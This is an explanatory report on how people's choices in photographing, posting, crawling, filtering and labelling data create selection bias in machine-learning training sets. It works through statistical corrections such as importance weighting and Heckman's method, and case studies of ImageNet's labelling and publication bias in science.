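# How human curation and selection of data shape what machine-learning systems learn about the world

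## How people choose the data that machines learn from

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from a collection of examples called its training set. Most large training sets consist of pictures and text that people made for one another, so somebody thought each item worth making and showing. In *The Ultimate Learning Machines*, a 2019 Wall Street Journal article comparing AI with small children, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote that people had curated the pictures that AI learns from, so that these "generally provide good examples and clear categories". She added that nobody posts the botched phone picture in which the cat has run half out of the frame. This report uses "curation" broadly, to mean any decision, by a person or a program, about which examples enter a training set and in what form.

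Gopnik mentioned the cat picture while comparing children with AI. She wrote that children can learn a new category from a handful of examples, such as a few storybook pictures of rhinos or unicorns, while AI in 2019 needed far more. She was still sceptical in a 2022 column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, judging that systems such as the language model GPT-3 coped badly with examples very different from their training data. These remarks describe the AI of 2019 and 2022. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science, though they still failed at some basic tasks. Better models do not by themselves make her remark about the cat false, because it concerns the data.

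### From the world to the training set

Someone might photograph her cat on a kitchen chair and, the same evening, explain on a home-repair forum how she stopped a tap from dripping. Before a model learns from the photograph or the post, each goes through a long series of steps, and at each step a person, or a program that a person set up, judges whether it should go further.

People have to notice something before they photograph it or write about it. Someone who photographs a cat because it looks funny, or writes a paragraph about a faulty tap because it annoys her, would not have recorded an empty chair or a working tap. This judgement about what deserves attention leaves almost no trace in the data, because hardly anyone keeps a record of what people ignored.

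When people record a moment, they also judge which version of it is the good one. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and *Salient Object Detection* (2014) describes this habit as the most common form of "capture bias", the vision researchers Torralba and Efros's term for the effect of composition on a dataset. Phones also make it easy to take twenty pictures instead of one. *Real-time Burst Photo Selection Using a Light-Head Adversarial Network* (2018) describes how people who hold down the shutter for a burst then go through the frames by hand, keep the best and discard the rest. Software can do some of this selection too. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) reports on models that rank photos by whether the subject is well lit, centred and in focus, and on others that learn to assess technical and aesthetic quality from people's ratings. The writer of the paragraph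 about the tap makes a similar selection when she leaves out her two failed attempts.

People choose which pictures to post based on what they want others to see. *I studied 5,000 phone images*, published in The Conversation, reports that participants photographed objects more often than people. But they shared pictures of people and animals most often, and shared pictures of places more often than pictures of objects. They liked to share images that they found flattering and that fit a consistent style. So even a complete archive of posted pictures would be a poor guide to what is on people's phones, let alone to what is in front of them.

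Then she writes a caption, which is a judgement about what the picture is of. Hers, "Miso has claimed my chair", mentions the chair but doesn't say that Miso is a cat. Many pictures have no real caption at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, looked at a public collection of 100 million Flickr photos and found that many had a filename for a title or camera settings for a description. Once they required a title or description in real English, 15 million photos remained. People who write long descriptions are not representative of photographers, and the collection was uneven even before this filtering. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) notes that it leans towards the United States and that some users supplied far more of it than others.

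Readers then shape the data too. One forum member upvotes the paragraph about the tap, and a plumbing blogger links to it. Both mean only that the advice was useful, but programs also use votes and links to select which pages to collect.

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of what it finds. The most important public crawler for language models is run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl about once a month and makes its archive free to use. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, by Common Crawl's count. In a 2024 study, the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of these crawls.

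Site owners can keep the crawler away with a robots.txt file, which it obeys. For other sites, selection depends mostly on links. Sebastian Nagel, who designed much of the selection at Common Crawl, explained in reply to a mailing-list question (Allison, 2024, *URL seeds?*) that the crawl is a stratified sample. Each registered domain, such as example.org, is a stratum, and the number of pages sampled from it depends on its harmonic centrality, a score that is high when short chains of links lead to the domain from many others. The score serves as a judgement of importance that combines the opinions of everyone who has placed a link. A participant in another thread, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, remarked that the selection "involves making some choices" and wished for an independent measurement of them.

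Common Crawl's own staff have since worked on one. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model the web as a core of well-linked pages that every crawl fetches, surrounded by a shell of short-lived pages of which each crawl fetches only a fraction $c$. If the core makes up a fraction $\kappa$ of all pages, its share of a single crawl is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c}$$

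which is larger than $\kappa$ whenever $c$ is below 1. To put invented numbers in: with a core of 10% and a crawler that reaches 20% of the shell, the core fills about 36% of the crawl. The plumbing blog's link has therefore done the tap paragraph a real service. And a page that the crawler never fetches is gone for good, as Paris and colleagues stress, since no later filter can recover it.

After collecting web pages, developers remove duplicates and harmful material and try to balance topics and sources. Many also use a program that scores text for quality. Radford and colleagues used a different kind of filter for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They searched the internet for pairs of an image and a text in which the text contained at least one of 500,000 queries, a list based on every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. A caption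 such as "Miso has claimed my chair" would qualify on the word "chair" alone, but a caption in Finnish might well not. They also kept no more than 20,000 pairs per query, which limited common words but left rare ones unaffected. That cap reflects a judgement about how much space each subject deserves, and it makes the dataset deliberately different from the web it came from.

The last step is labelling, which means attaching to each example the answer that the learner should predict. A worker has to pick a category for a photograph, and it may not be obvious whether the picture should count as "cat" or "chair". *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) observes that categories are often poorly defined and that different labellers may give the same type of object different labels. It also points to a less visible decision, which is choosing the pictures that represent "the rest of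 the world" when a model learns what a cat is not.

### How a model learns from what is left

In supervised learning, each example comes with a label from an outside source. The model predicts "dog" for Miso, a formula measures the error, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. In self-supervised learning, the answer comes from the example itself. A program hides the next word of the tap paragraph, the model predicts it, and the program compares the prediction with the hidden word. Because nobody needs to label the text, developers can use billions of pages of it.

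Large models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous and varied collection of data, mostly through self-supervised learning. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller amounts of more deliberately chosen material. For this stage, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further training on specialised data, rewards based on people's ratings of the model's answers, and rewards for solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Developers want both stages to help the model generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in the training set. For example, a model trained on well-framed pictures of cats has to generalise when it is given a picture of a cat's tail leaving the frame.

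CLIP falls somewhere between the two kinds of learning. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Each training step uses 32,768 images with their captions. Only 32,768 of the more than one billion possible pairings are real, and training moves the numbers for real pairs closer together and those for the other pairs further apart. To classify a new picture, the user supplies category names and chooses the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. With this method, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that people had sorted into categories. CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 had trained.

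*The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists CLIP among the models pretrained on "massive unlabeled or weakly labeled datasets". Radford and colleagues noted that researchers had described very similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. The inconsistency is harmless as long as nobody takes "unlabelled" to mean that people didn't choose the data. No worker sorted CLIP's pictures into categories, but someone thought each picture was worth putting online, and someone placed words beside it. Similarly, when a language model learns to predict the next word of a paragraph, that word is there because the writer chose it.

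### The argument, and what would count against it

Gopnik's remark contains the beginnings of an argument. Spelt out, it has four premises:

1. People choose what enters the data.
2. The chosen sample differs systematically from the world.
3. A learner absorbs the choice together with the world.
4. It therefore generalises differently from a learner with raw experience, that is, with what it senses or brings about itself, before other people have chosen or labelled any of it.

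In this report, people choose data when they, or rules they wrote, sort the items and keep some of them. Some data may not be chosen in this way. Footage from a camera that runs all day, or a robot's log of its own movements, contains a great deal that nobody picked out, and if models came to learn mainly from such records, the argument would not apply to them. Counting every human influence as a choice, including switching the camera on, would make it impossible to refute the claim that people choose the data, but would also make the claim rather useless.

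Showing that the sample does not differ from the world would require an independent record to compare it with, such as pictures taken at random moments or official counts of events that people also write about. If the frequencies agreed, or if the differences were random and shrank as collections grew, there would be no systematic gap (selection bias) for a model to learn. This comparison is difficult because it isn't always clear what the whole is. Common Crawl tries to make every monthly crawl a representative and diverse sample of the web. But when Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked what share of the open web the crawls cover, Henry Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", since servers now generate most pages on request and the total has no limit. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) avoids part of this problem by training a classifier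 to predict which of several collections an image came from. If the predictions are accurate, the collections differ from one another, and at most one of them can match the world. Inaccurate predictions would prove less, because all the collections might lack the same kinds of images, such as badly taken photos.

Experiments can test whether a learner absorbs the choice. The cleanest test is to train the same model twice, on data selected in two different ways, and compare how the two versions behave. Finding no difference would count against the premise, and so would finding a model that undoes the selection. Text contains a good deal of information about its own gaps, including accident statistics alongside the accident reports, so a model could in principle learn both how often things happen and how often people mention them, and keep the two apart. This premise seems the most open of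 the four, since a model that reproduces people's emphasis when it writes a story might still give the true frequency when someone asks for it.

Even if learners generalise differently from curated data than from raw experience, they do not necessarily generalise worse. Clear examples may be what a beginner needs, and children also learn from curated data, such as the pictures of rhinos in Gopnik's storybook example. Comparing a child with a model cannot settle much, because the two differ in many ways besides their data. In her 2022 column, Gopnik credited children's skill with new situations to the abstract models they build and to their active exploring, and either could explain that skill without unselected data. A better test would train the same learning program once on raw experience and once on curated data. If it made the same mistakes on new cases both times, the premise that curation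 changes how it generalises would be wrong. If the results differed at first but the gap closed as the curated collection grew, the premise would be true only of small collections.

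## Selection bias: when the sample differs from the world

The second premise of the argument is that the chosen sample differs systematically from the world. To make this exact, imagine a list of every item that could have entered a dataset, such as every cat photo that anyone has taken. Each item on the list has a marker $S$, which is 1 if the item got into the dataset and 0 if it did not. Let $p(x)$ be the share of the list that consists of items of kind $x$, and $P(S=1 \mid x)$ the probability that an item of that kind gets in. By Bayes' rule, the share of such items in the dataset is

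$$p(x \mid S=1) = \frac{p(x)\,P(S=1 \mid x)}{P(S=1)}$$

where $P(S=1)$ is the fraction of the whole list that gets in. If every kind of item has the same chance, $P(S=1 \mid x)$ equals $P(S=1)$, the two cancel, and the dataset has the same make-up as the list. Selection bias arises when the chances differ.

To put invented numbers on Gopnik's botched cat picture, suppose that 70% of all cat photos are botched, and that owners post 0.5% of the botched ones and 20% of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 photos, owners would post on average 3.5 of the 700 botched ones and 60 of the 300 clear ones. The probability that a photo is posted, $P(S=1)$, is therefore 0.0635, and botched photos make up 3.5 out of 63.5 online, or about 5.5%.

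Collecting more photos online would not change that figure. Even a billion would only give a very precise estimate of 5.5%. A random sample of 1,000 photos from the full list would also miss the true 70%, typically by a point or two, but this sampling error comes from chance and shrinks as the sample grows.

Selection bias is also different from social prejudice. Owners who leave out blurred pictures aren't prejudiced against anybody, and a complete archive of one firm's hiring decisions records those decisions accurately even if the managers were bigots. But the two can occur together. Sociologists who compare the sentences of black and white defendants may study only those who were convicted. Winship and Mare (1992) point out in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* that arrest, prosecution and conviction have each already selected this group. If police arrest members of one group on thinner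 evidence, the convicted members of that group will differ from other convicts in ways that the sentencing records do not show.

### Weighting the sample back towards the world

Selection multiplies the frequency of each kind of item by $P(S=1 \mid x)/P(S=1)$, so a statistician who knows the chances can multiply by the inverse:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=1 \mid x)}$$

For spoiled photos this weight is 0.0635/0.005, or 12.7, and for clear ones it is 0.0635/0.2, or about 0.32. During training, each spoiled photo counts as nearly thirteen photos and each clear one as about a third of a photo, which brings the spoiled share back up to 70%. Statisticians call this importance weighting. A quality filter for web text also changes the weights of documents, but it shifts the collection towards documents that somebody trusts instead of back towards the proportions found in the world.

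Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, proved that the weights correct the bias for any classifier and any measure of error, provided that selection does not depend on the right answer once $x$ is known and that every $x$ has some chance of being selected. The average error over the sample contains the factor $P(S=1 \mid x)/P(S=1)$ for every $x$, and the weight cancels it. Zadrozny illustrated the result with records of gifts to a charity, where the average gift was 15.62. She drew samples in which people with lower incomes had a 30% chance of inclusion and those with higher incomes a 90% chance. Since richer donors gave more, the unweighted averages were consistently too high. The weighted averages from 1,000 such samples centred on 15.62, with slightly more scatter.

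That scatter can become serious. Of 1,000 online cat photos, about 55 are spoiled, and weighting gives those 55 photos 70% of the total weight. If a dozen of them happen to show the same blurry tabby, that one cat will strongly influence what the model learns. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, warned of large estimation errors when selection is strong and labelled data are limited. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still says that standard importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples.

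If owners never post spoiled photos, reweighting can't correct the sample, because the formula would divide by zero and there would be no spoiled photos online to give extra weight to. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes a case of this in drug discovery. Models that predict whether a compound is toxic learn from compounds that companies chose to test. Chemists set other compounds aside because they looked dangerous, so nobody measured their effects. Generative AI now proposes molecules similar to the excluded ones, and the toxicity models have to judge them. Dunn and Beltran conclude that no reweighting can recover the missing outcomes where chemists applied an exclusion rule without exception. A model may score as well as ever on its usual tests even though the evidence no longer supports what people use it for. They also warn against assuming that the excluded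 compounds were toxic, since some exclusions reflected the technology or the caution of their time.

### When a lopsided mix of inputs does harm

In the cat example, selection depended only on the picture. A blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat whether or not the owner posts it, so selection changes the mix of inputs but not the right answer for each one. This is called covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input), and whether it does harm depends on the model.

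Suppose a simple model can hold only one rule for recognising cats. A rule based on ears and whiskers gets 95% of clear photos right and 40% of spoiled ones, while a cruder rule based on fur gets 80% of both. On the online photos, the ears rule scores 92% and the fur rule 80%, so training selects the ears rule. On all the photos that people take, the ears rule scores only 56.5%, while the fur rule still scores 80%. A larger model that could use the ears rule for clear photos and the fur rule for spoiled ones would learn the same thing from either mix, as long as it saw enough spoiled photos to learn the second rule.

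Tian (2024) derives the general reason in *Lecture 3*. For any single input, a model's expected error, on the usual measure, is smallest when the model assigns each answer its true probability. If some setting of the model does this at every input, that setting also has the smallest average error, whatever the mix of inputs.

Tian credits this analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, the statistician who introduced importance weighting to the study of covariate shift. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) found that as the amount of data grows without limit, the best weight is the ratio of an input's frequency in the population to its frequency in the sample, the $w(x)$ above, unless some setting of the model can match the truth, in which case equal weights are best. For samples of moderate size, the best weighting lies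 between equal weights and the full ratio, and Shimodaira chose its strength by estimating the expected error.

Zadrozny tested several learning methods on Adult, a standard set of census records, after making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. With logistic regression, which fits a simple curve to the probability of each answer, the gap between training on biased and unbiased data narrowed as the data grew. With naive Bayes, which treats an input's features as unrelated within each class, adding more biased data raised the error rate. A support vector machine, which looks for the best boundary between classes, improved with more data but never closed the gap. Decision trees did well even though Zadrozny's analysis had suggested that they would be sensitive to the selection. She concluded that selection bias does not affect logistic regression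 once there are enough data. Shimodaira's result implies that this holds only if the curve can fit the true relation. It could in her synthetic illustration because she had generated the data from such a curve.

Large neural networks are far more flexible than any of these methods, so their problem is more likely to be too few examples from the rarer regions than too few rules. Experiments are needed to show how much a model's size helps it cope with junk data. Flexibility doesn't remove selection bias from testing, because an average score depends on the mix of test cases even if the model has learned every region perfectly. This is why Zadrozny thought correcting for selection was more important when evaluating a classifier than when training one. Someone who tested the ears rule on online photos would report 92% and have no reason to suspect that the real figure was 56.5%.

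### When selection depends on the answer

Suppose a model has to predict whether a chemical reaction will work. Again with invented numbers, 20% of attempts succeed, and chemists publish 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures. Out of 100 attempts, they publish 18 successes and 8 failures, so about 69% of published attempts succeed. The right answer for a given input differs between the sample and the world, so this is a conditional shift. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because fitting the published record perfectly means predicting 69%. With 10,000 attempts, chemists would publish 1,800 successes and 800 failures, and the model would be more confident in the same wrong figure.

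A statistician with only the published record cannot correct this bias. Imagine a second world, in which 69% of attempts succeed and chemists publish 26% of all attempts, whatever the result. They too would publish 18 successes and 8 failures out of every 100 attempts. Since both worlds produce the same record, no analysis of it can tell them apart. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) used a similar pair of worlds to show that it can be impossible to recover the true probability of $y$ given $x$, however many samples one collects. They also proved a general theorem for any diagram of what causes what, including what causes selection. Without further assumptions or data, one can recover that probability from a selected sample if and only if the diagram makes selection independent of $y$ once $x$ is known.

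Some comparisons remain accurate despite this selection. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and because chemists publish successes nine times as readily as failures, publication multiplies the odds of success by nine. Suppose a second method succeeds half the time. The true odds are 0.25 for the first method and 1 for the second, and the published odds are 2.25 and 9. In both cases the second method's odds are four times as high. A learner could therefore find out from the published record which method is better, and by what odds ratio, while being badly wrong about how often either works. This depends on chemists treating both methods alike when they decide what to publish. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the exact condition under which selected data still yield the right odds ratio.

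Drug trials offer a parallel that can be measured, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds records of trials that companies never published. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 trials of antidepressants. The FDA judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies and researchers published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the others, so positive trials made up half of all the trials but about 68% of the published ones.

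Ten of the published negative trials were also presented as positive, because the journal articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. These ten have wrong labels, which is a different fault from selection bias. A reader needs the FDA's own reviews to find and correct them, and even then the 27 negative trials that nobody published would still be missing from the literature.

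*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems for research will inherit the literature's shortage of failures. It measures the problem by a "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan's rough estimate is 92% minus 36%, or 0.56. But because both terms cover only published hypotheses, the measure is better at detecting false claims in print than failures that were never published. In the invented chemistry example, every report is truthful, so the gap would be zero, although the record shows a success rate of 69% and the real rate is 20%.

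Registered Reports, which a journal commits to publishing whatever the result, come closer to measuring how many failures are missing from the standard literature. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The gap is very large, though some of it may come from researchers choosing the format for riskier ideas. Lee hypothesizes that language models trained on the standard literature overestimate how often experiments succeed, and proposes to test this by asking models to predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials.

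In chemistry, researchers have tried adding failed reactions to a model's training data. Most models in the field learn from successful reactions in patents, according to *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained such a model on a small, thoroughly documented set of reactions. With only 22 successful reactions, ordinary training left accuracy where it started, at about 55%. Also using 748 failed reactions, through a system of rewards, raised it to about 59%. With 220 successful reactions, though, ordinary training on the successes alone reached 68%, compared with 63% for the method that used failures. Failures seem to be most useful when successes are scarce. The experiment measured accuracy only in predicting the products of reactions that work, so it does not test whether a model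 learns how often reactions fail.

### Correlations that selection creates

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated traits. Suppose a cat owner has 400 photos, half sharp and half blurred. Half the photos in each group show the cat doing something funny, so sharpness and funniness are unrelated. The owner posts every photo that is sharp or funny, leaving out only the 100 that are neither. The posted photos include 200 sharp ones, half of them funny, and 100 blurred ones, all of them funny. A model trained on them would learn that blur reliably indicates a funny cat, which is true of the posted photos but not of the 100 left out.

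This kind of selection can also hide a real relationship. Winship and Mare describe studies within particular colleges which found that scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted graduation poorly. But those students had all applied, been admitted and decided to attend, and those with low scores probably had other strengths that the researchers could not observe. When Charles Manski and David Wise analysed these steps together with graduation, they found that the score was a strong predictor.

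Randomised experiments don't eliminate selection bias. A trial may assign participants to treatments at random, but *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) observes that an earlier selection has already determined who takes part.

### What a correction needs to know

The best-known correction for selection that depends on the answer comes from the economist James Heckman, who published it in 1979. Economists who study what determines women's wages see wages only for women who have jobs, and the wage that a woman can expect affects whether she takes one. Heckman showed that one can treat the resulting bias as a variable missing from the analysis. Among the women with jobs, the expected wage $y$ of a woman with characteristics $x$ is

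$$E(y \mid x, S=1) = \beta x + c\,\lambda$$

Here $\beta x$ is the relation that holds for all women, and $c\lambda$ is the average effect of unobserved factors, such as ambition, among those who have jobs. An ordinary regression leaves out $c\lambda$ and wrongly attributes its effect to $x$. Heckman's method first uses data on all women, with jobs or without, to estimate each one's probability of having a job. It then calculates $\lambda$ from that probability and adds it to the wage regression as a variable.

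The method assumes that the relation is linear and that the unobserved factors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and Winship and Mare warn that its results may be sensitive to violations of such assumptions. Newer methods also rely on assumptions about selection. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026), for instance, sets out a condition under which researchers can estimate a treatment's effect from the selected sample. The condition is that, among people with the same treatment and observed characteristics, whether an outcome is recorded does not depend on what the outcome is.

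Outside data can sometimes take the place of a strong assumption. Suppose that graduates of a job-training programme answer a survey about their earnings more often if they also have a university degree. Among those with a degree, earnings make no difference to who answers, and the same is true among those without. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that one can then recover the true distribution of earnings by combining two sources:

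$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c, S=1)\,P(c \mid x)$$

The survey gives the earnings $y$ of people in each group $c$, and the programme's register gives the true size of each group among the people $x$ who took the training. If earnings affect who answers the survey, even within a group, the register is not enough to correct the bias.

Heckman's method and the survey correction both need information from outside the selected sample. Developers can have this information for the last steps in making a training set. If they keep the pages they crawled before filtering, they know exactly which documents their filter removed, and can compare the filtered and unfiltered collections or train a model on each. Nobody has a similar list of the cat photos that people deleted or the repairs that nobody wrote about. To learn about those, researchers have to collect separate evidence, as the FDA did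 when it required companies to register their trials in advance.

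## Labels and typical examples in image collections

The photograph of Miso on the kitchen chair goes through one more selection when it gets a label. A label rests on four judgements, which different people usually make at different times. Someone draws up the list of categories, which may or may not include "chair". Someone words the question for the annotators, the people who assign or check labels. Someone sets the rule for merging their answers into one. And someone, or a program, chooses which images the annotators see. The finished dataset records none of these judgements, only the resulting label, which for Miso's photo is "tabby".

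### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, the collection on which Radford and colleagues tested CLIP, is a well-documented case. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented it in 2009, and the version most researchers used has 1,000 categories and more than a million images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) retraced how ImageNet was built and measured how the steps affected the resulting dataset.

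The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts and arranges those concepts from general to specific. The 1,000 on the list are an odd assortment. About 120 are dog breeds, but only five are kinds of domestic cat. The list includes barber chairs, rocking chairs, folding chairs and thrones, but no plain kitchen chairs. Miso's photo could therefore be labeled as a tabby, but not as the kitchen chair she was sitting on.

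To find images, the makers typed each concept's synonyms into several search engines, in several languages. They also added the name of a broader concept, so the search for "whippet" included "whippet dog". Every picture this search returned had "whippet" as its proposed label before anybody looked at it.

The makers then used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a description of one category, links to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and was asked to tick every picture that contained an object of that category, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. Several workers went through each grid, and a picture entered ImageNet if a convincing majority had ticked it. The required majority varied by category. Workers could only accept or reject the label that came from the search query.

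### What the question does to the answer

ImageNet asked workers whether an image contained a particular object, such as a whippet, which is a different question from what the image shows. To measure the difference, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images from the part of ImageNet reserved for testing, ten per category. They collected about 14 possible labels for each image from ImageNet's own label and the best guesses of ten models, then asked workers ImageNet's question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Even when workers saw only one object in an image, they often accepted as many as ten categories for it.

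The question is leading because it names one category and doesn't tell the worker what the others are. Someone who sees a small rough-haired dog under the words "Norfolk terrier" has little reason to say no, unless she knows that ImageNet contains 24 breeds of terrier. When Tsipras and colleagues showed other workers the most likely labels together and had them pick one for each object, they chose far fewer labels than workers who were asked about one category at a time.

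If a search engine returned the wrong breed, the workers were unlikely to catch it. For some pairs of categories, they accepted both labels on images of either. On some of these pairs, none of the models did much better than chance, probably because the search results had mixed up the two categories and nobody had corrected them. Models did well on other pairs that confused the workers just as much, probably because the search results had mostly matched the right category. In both cases, the quality of the labels depended mostly on the search engine.

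Asking workers about one category at a time also misses other objects in the image. When workers could name everything they saw, they found objects from at least two ImageNet categories in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. Models scored more than ten points lower on these images than on the others. Nearly all of that gap disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object in the image as correct.

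In 650 of the images with several objects, most workers thought the main object was something other than what the label named. Some of these images show a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet. People tend to call the military uniform the main object, but the label is "pickelhaube" because that was the search term. Models trained on ImageNet also predict "pickelhaube", and across the 650 images they predict the official label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. Nothing about a soldier makes the helmet the correct label, so the models must have learned that this collection labels a uniform with a spiked helmet as the helmet, which reflects how the collectors searched. The third premise of the argument, that a learner absorbs the collectors' choices along with facts about the world, holds here, although the effect concerns only about one image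 in fifteen.

### Wrong labels and outvoted ones

Some labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that looked suspicious given a model's predictions, and Mechanical Turk workers then judged the flagged cases. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, and at least 6% were wrong in ImageNet's test images. The true rates could be higher because the workers checked only flagged labels. Larger networks reproduced more of the labelling mistakes than smaller ones, so a large network can score higher than a small one on the official labels but lower on the corrected ones.

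A label often can't be called right or wrong, because people disagree about what the image shows. In a study by Tsipras and colleagues, workers saw a short list of labels that included the official one, but they agreed with it for only about 80% of images. Many of the remaining images show several objects, or a dog whose breed only an expert could identify.

Suppose that ten people look at a picture of a terrier, and six say "Scotch terrier" and four say "toy terrier". Under a majority rule, the picture is labeled "Scotch terrier", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. This is a conditional shift, as described in the previous section, because people who see the picture give that answer 60% of the time and the dataset gives it 100% of the time. A model that fits the labels perfectly will be too confident about pictures that people find hard to label. If the four who said "toy terrier"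 were the ones who knew about dogs, the model will also have learned the non-experts' mistake. A picture that splits the vote evenly may get no label and be dropped, so the rule for merging answers also affects which images the dataset includes.

Researchers can avoid losing the disagreements between annotators by keeping every vote. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected about 50 judgements on each of 10,000 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. They trained some networks on the full spread of answers and others on one label per picture. The first group did better on pictures from other collections. The disagreements evidently contained real information, for instance that a particular cat looks rather like a dog.

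### Typical examples and common ones

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave American students a long list of things and asked them to rate how good an example of its category each one was. They rated a robin as an excellent example of a bird and a penguin as a poor one, and people also took less time to confirm that a robin is a bird. Psychologists call how good an example something is its typicality, which is different from its frequency. Chickens are by far the most numerous birds on earth, but the students rated them well below robins.

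Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) proposed an explanation in *Family Resemblances*. They had people list the attributes of twenty members of a category, such as twenty pieces of furniture, and gave each member $i$ the score

$$F(i) = \sum_{a \in A(i)} n_a$$

where $A(i)$ is the set of attributes that people listed for $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of the twenty members that have attribute $a$. A chair gets a high score because it shares its attributes with many other pieces of furniture, and a telephone, which was also on the list, gets a low one. The scores closely followed people's ratings of typicality. Because the formula counts kinds of thing, another billion chickens would not make the chicken a more typical bird. Frequency is not irrelevant, though. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found in 1985 that typicality also depends on how often people come across something as a member of the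 category.

Some views of an object are also more typical than others. In 1981 Stephen Palmer, Rosch and Paul Chase showed people photographs of everyday objects from different angles. People agreed fairly well on which view was best, often one from slightly above and to the side, and they named objects fastest from the views they preferred. Mezuman and Weiss (2012), in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, searched for the same objects online and found that the most common view in the results was the one people had preferred. Photographers' habit of centring their subject, described in the first section, also makes typical views more common in image collections.

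Search engines also affect which pictures enter a collection. An engine that matches a query to the words beside a picture will mostly find pictures whose main subject is the thing searched for, since captions leave out much of what appears incidentally. An engine can also rank pictures by appearance. In *VisualRank* (2008), Jing and Baluja of Google proposed placing first the pictures that most resemble the other results for the same query. Much like Rosch and Mervis's score for furniture, this method ranks an unusual picture low because it has little in common with the others, just as a telephone has little in common with other furniture.

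Annotators then judge whether each image shows a given category, and the share who say it does is the image's selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) includes three ImageNet pictures of thrones, with the lowest, median and highest selection frequency, and the thrones get easier to recognise as the frequency rises. ImageNet's makers kept only pictures with a high share of votes. That removed many wrong search results, but also pictures of real thrones that didn't look much like thrones, because a count of votes cannot distinguish the two.

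These preferences multiply. Suppose that people post typical pictures four times as readily as odd ones, that search engines return them five times as readily, and that annotators accept them twice as readily. A typical picture is then 40 times as likely as an odd one to reach the dataset, although no single step favors it more than fivefold. ImageNet's makers tried to add variety by searching in several languages and telling workers to ignore clutter, but workers could only approve pictures that someone had posted.

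### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much ImageNet's results depended on the particular pictures in it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original.

The Berkeley researchers had expected selection frequency to matter and tried to keep it constant. They collected candidate pictures from Flickr, had workers judge them alongside some ImageNet pictures, and matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each category. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

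They also made two more versions from the same candidates. One used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and models scored about 3 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The other used the pictures that workers had selected most often, and models scored about 2 points higher on it than on ImageNet. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest of the three versions, although the categories, source and models were the same.

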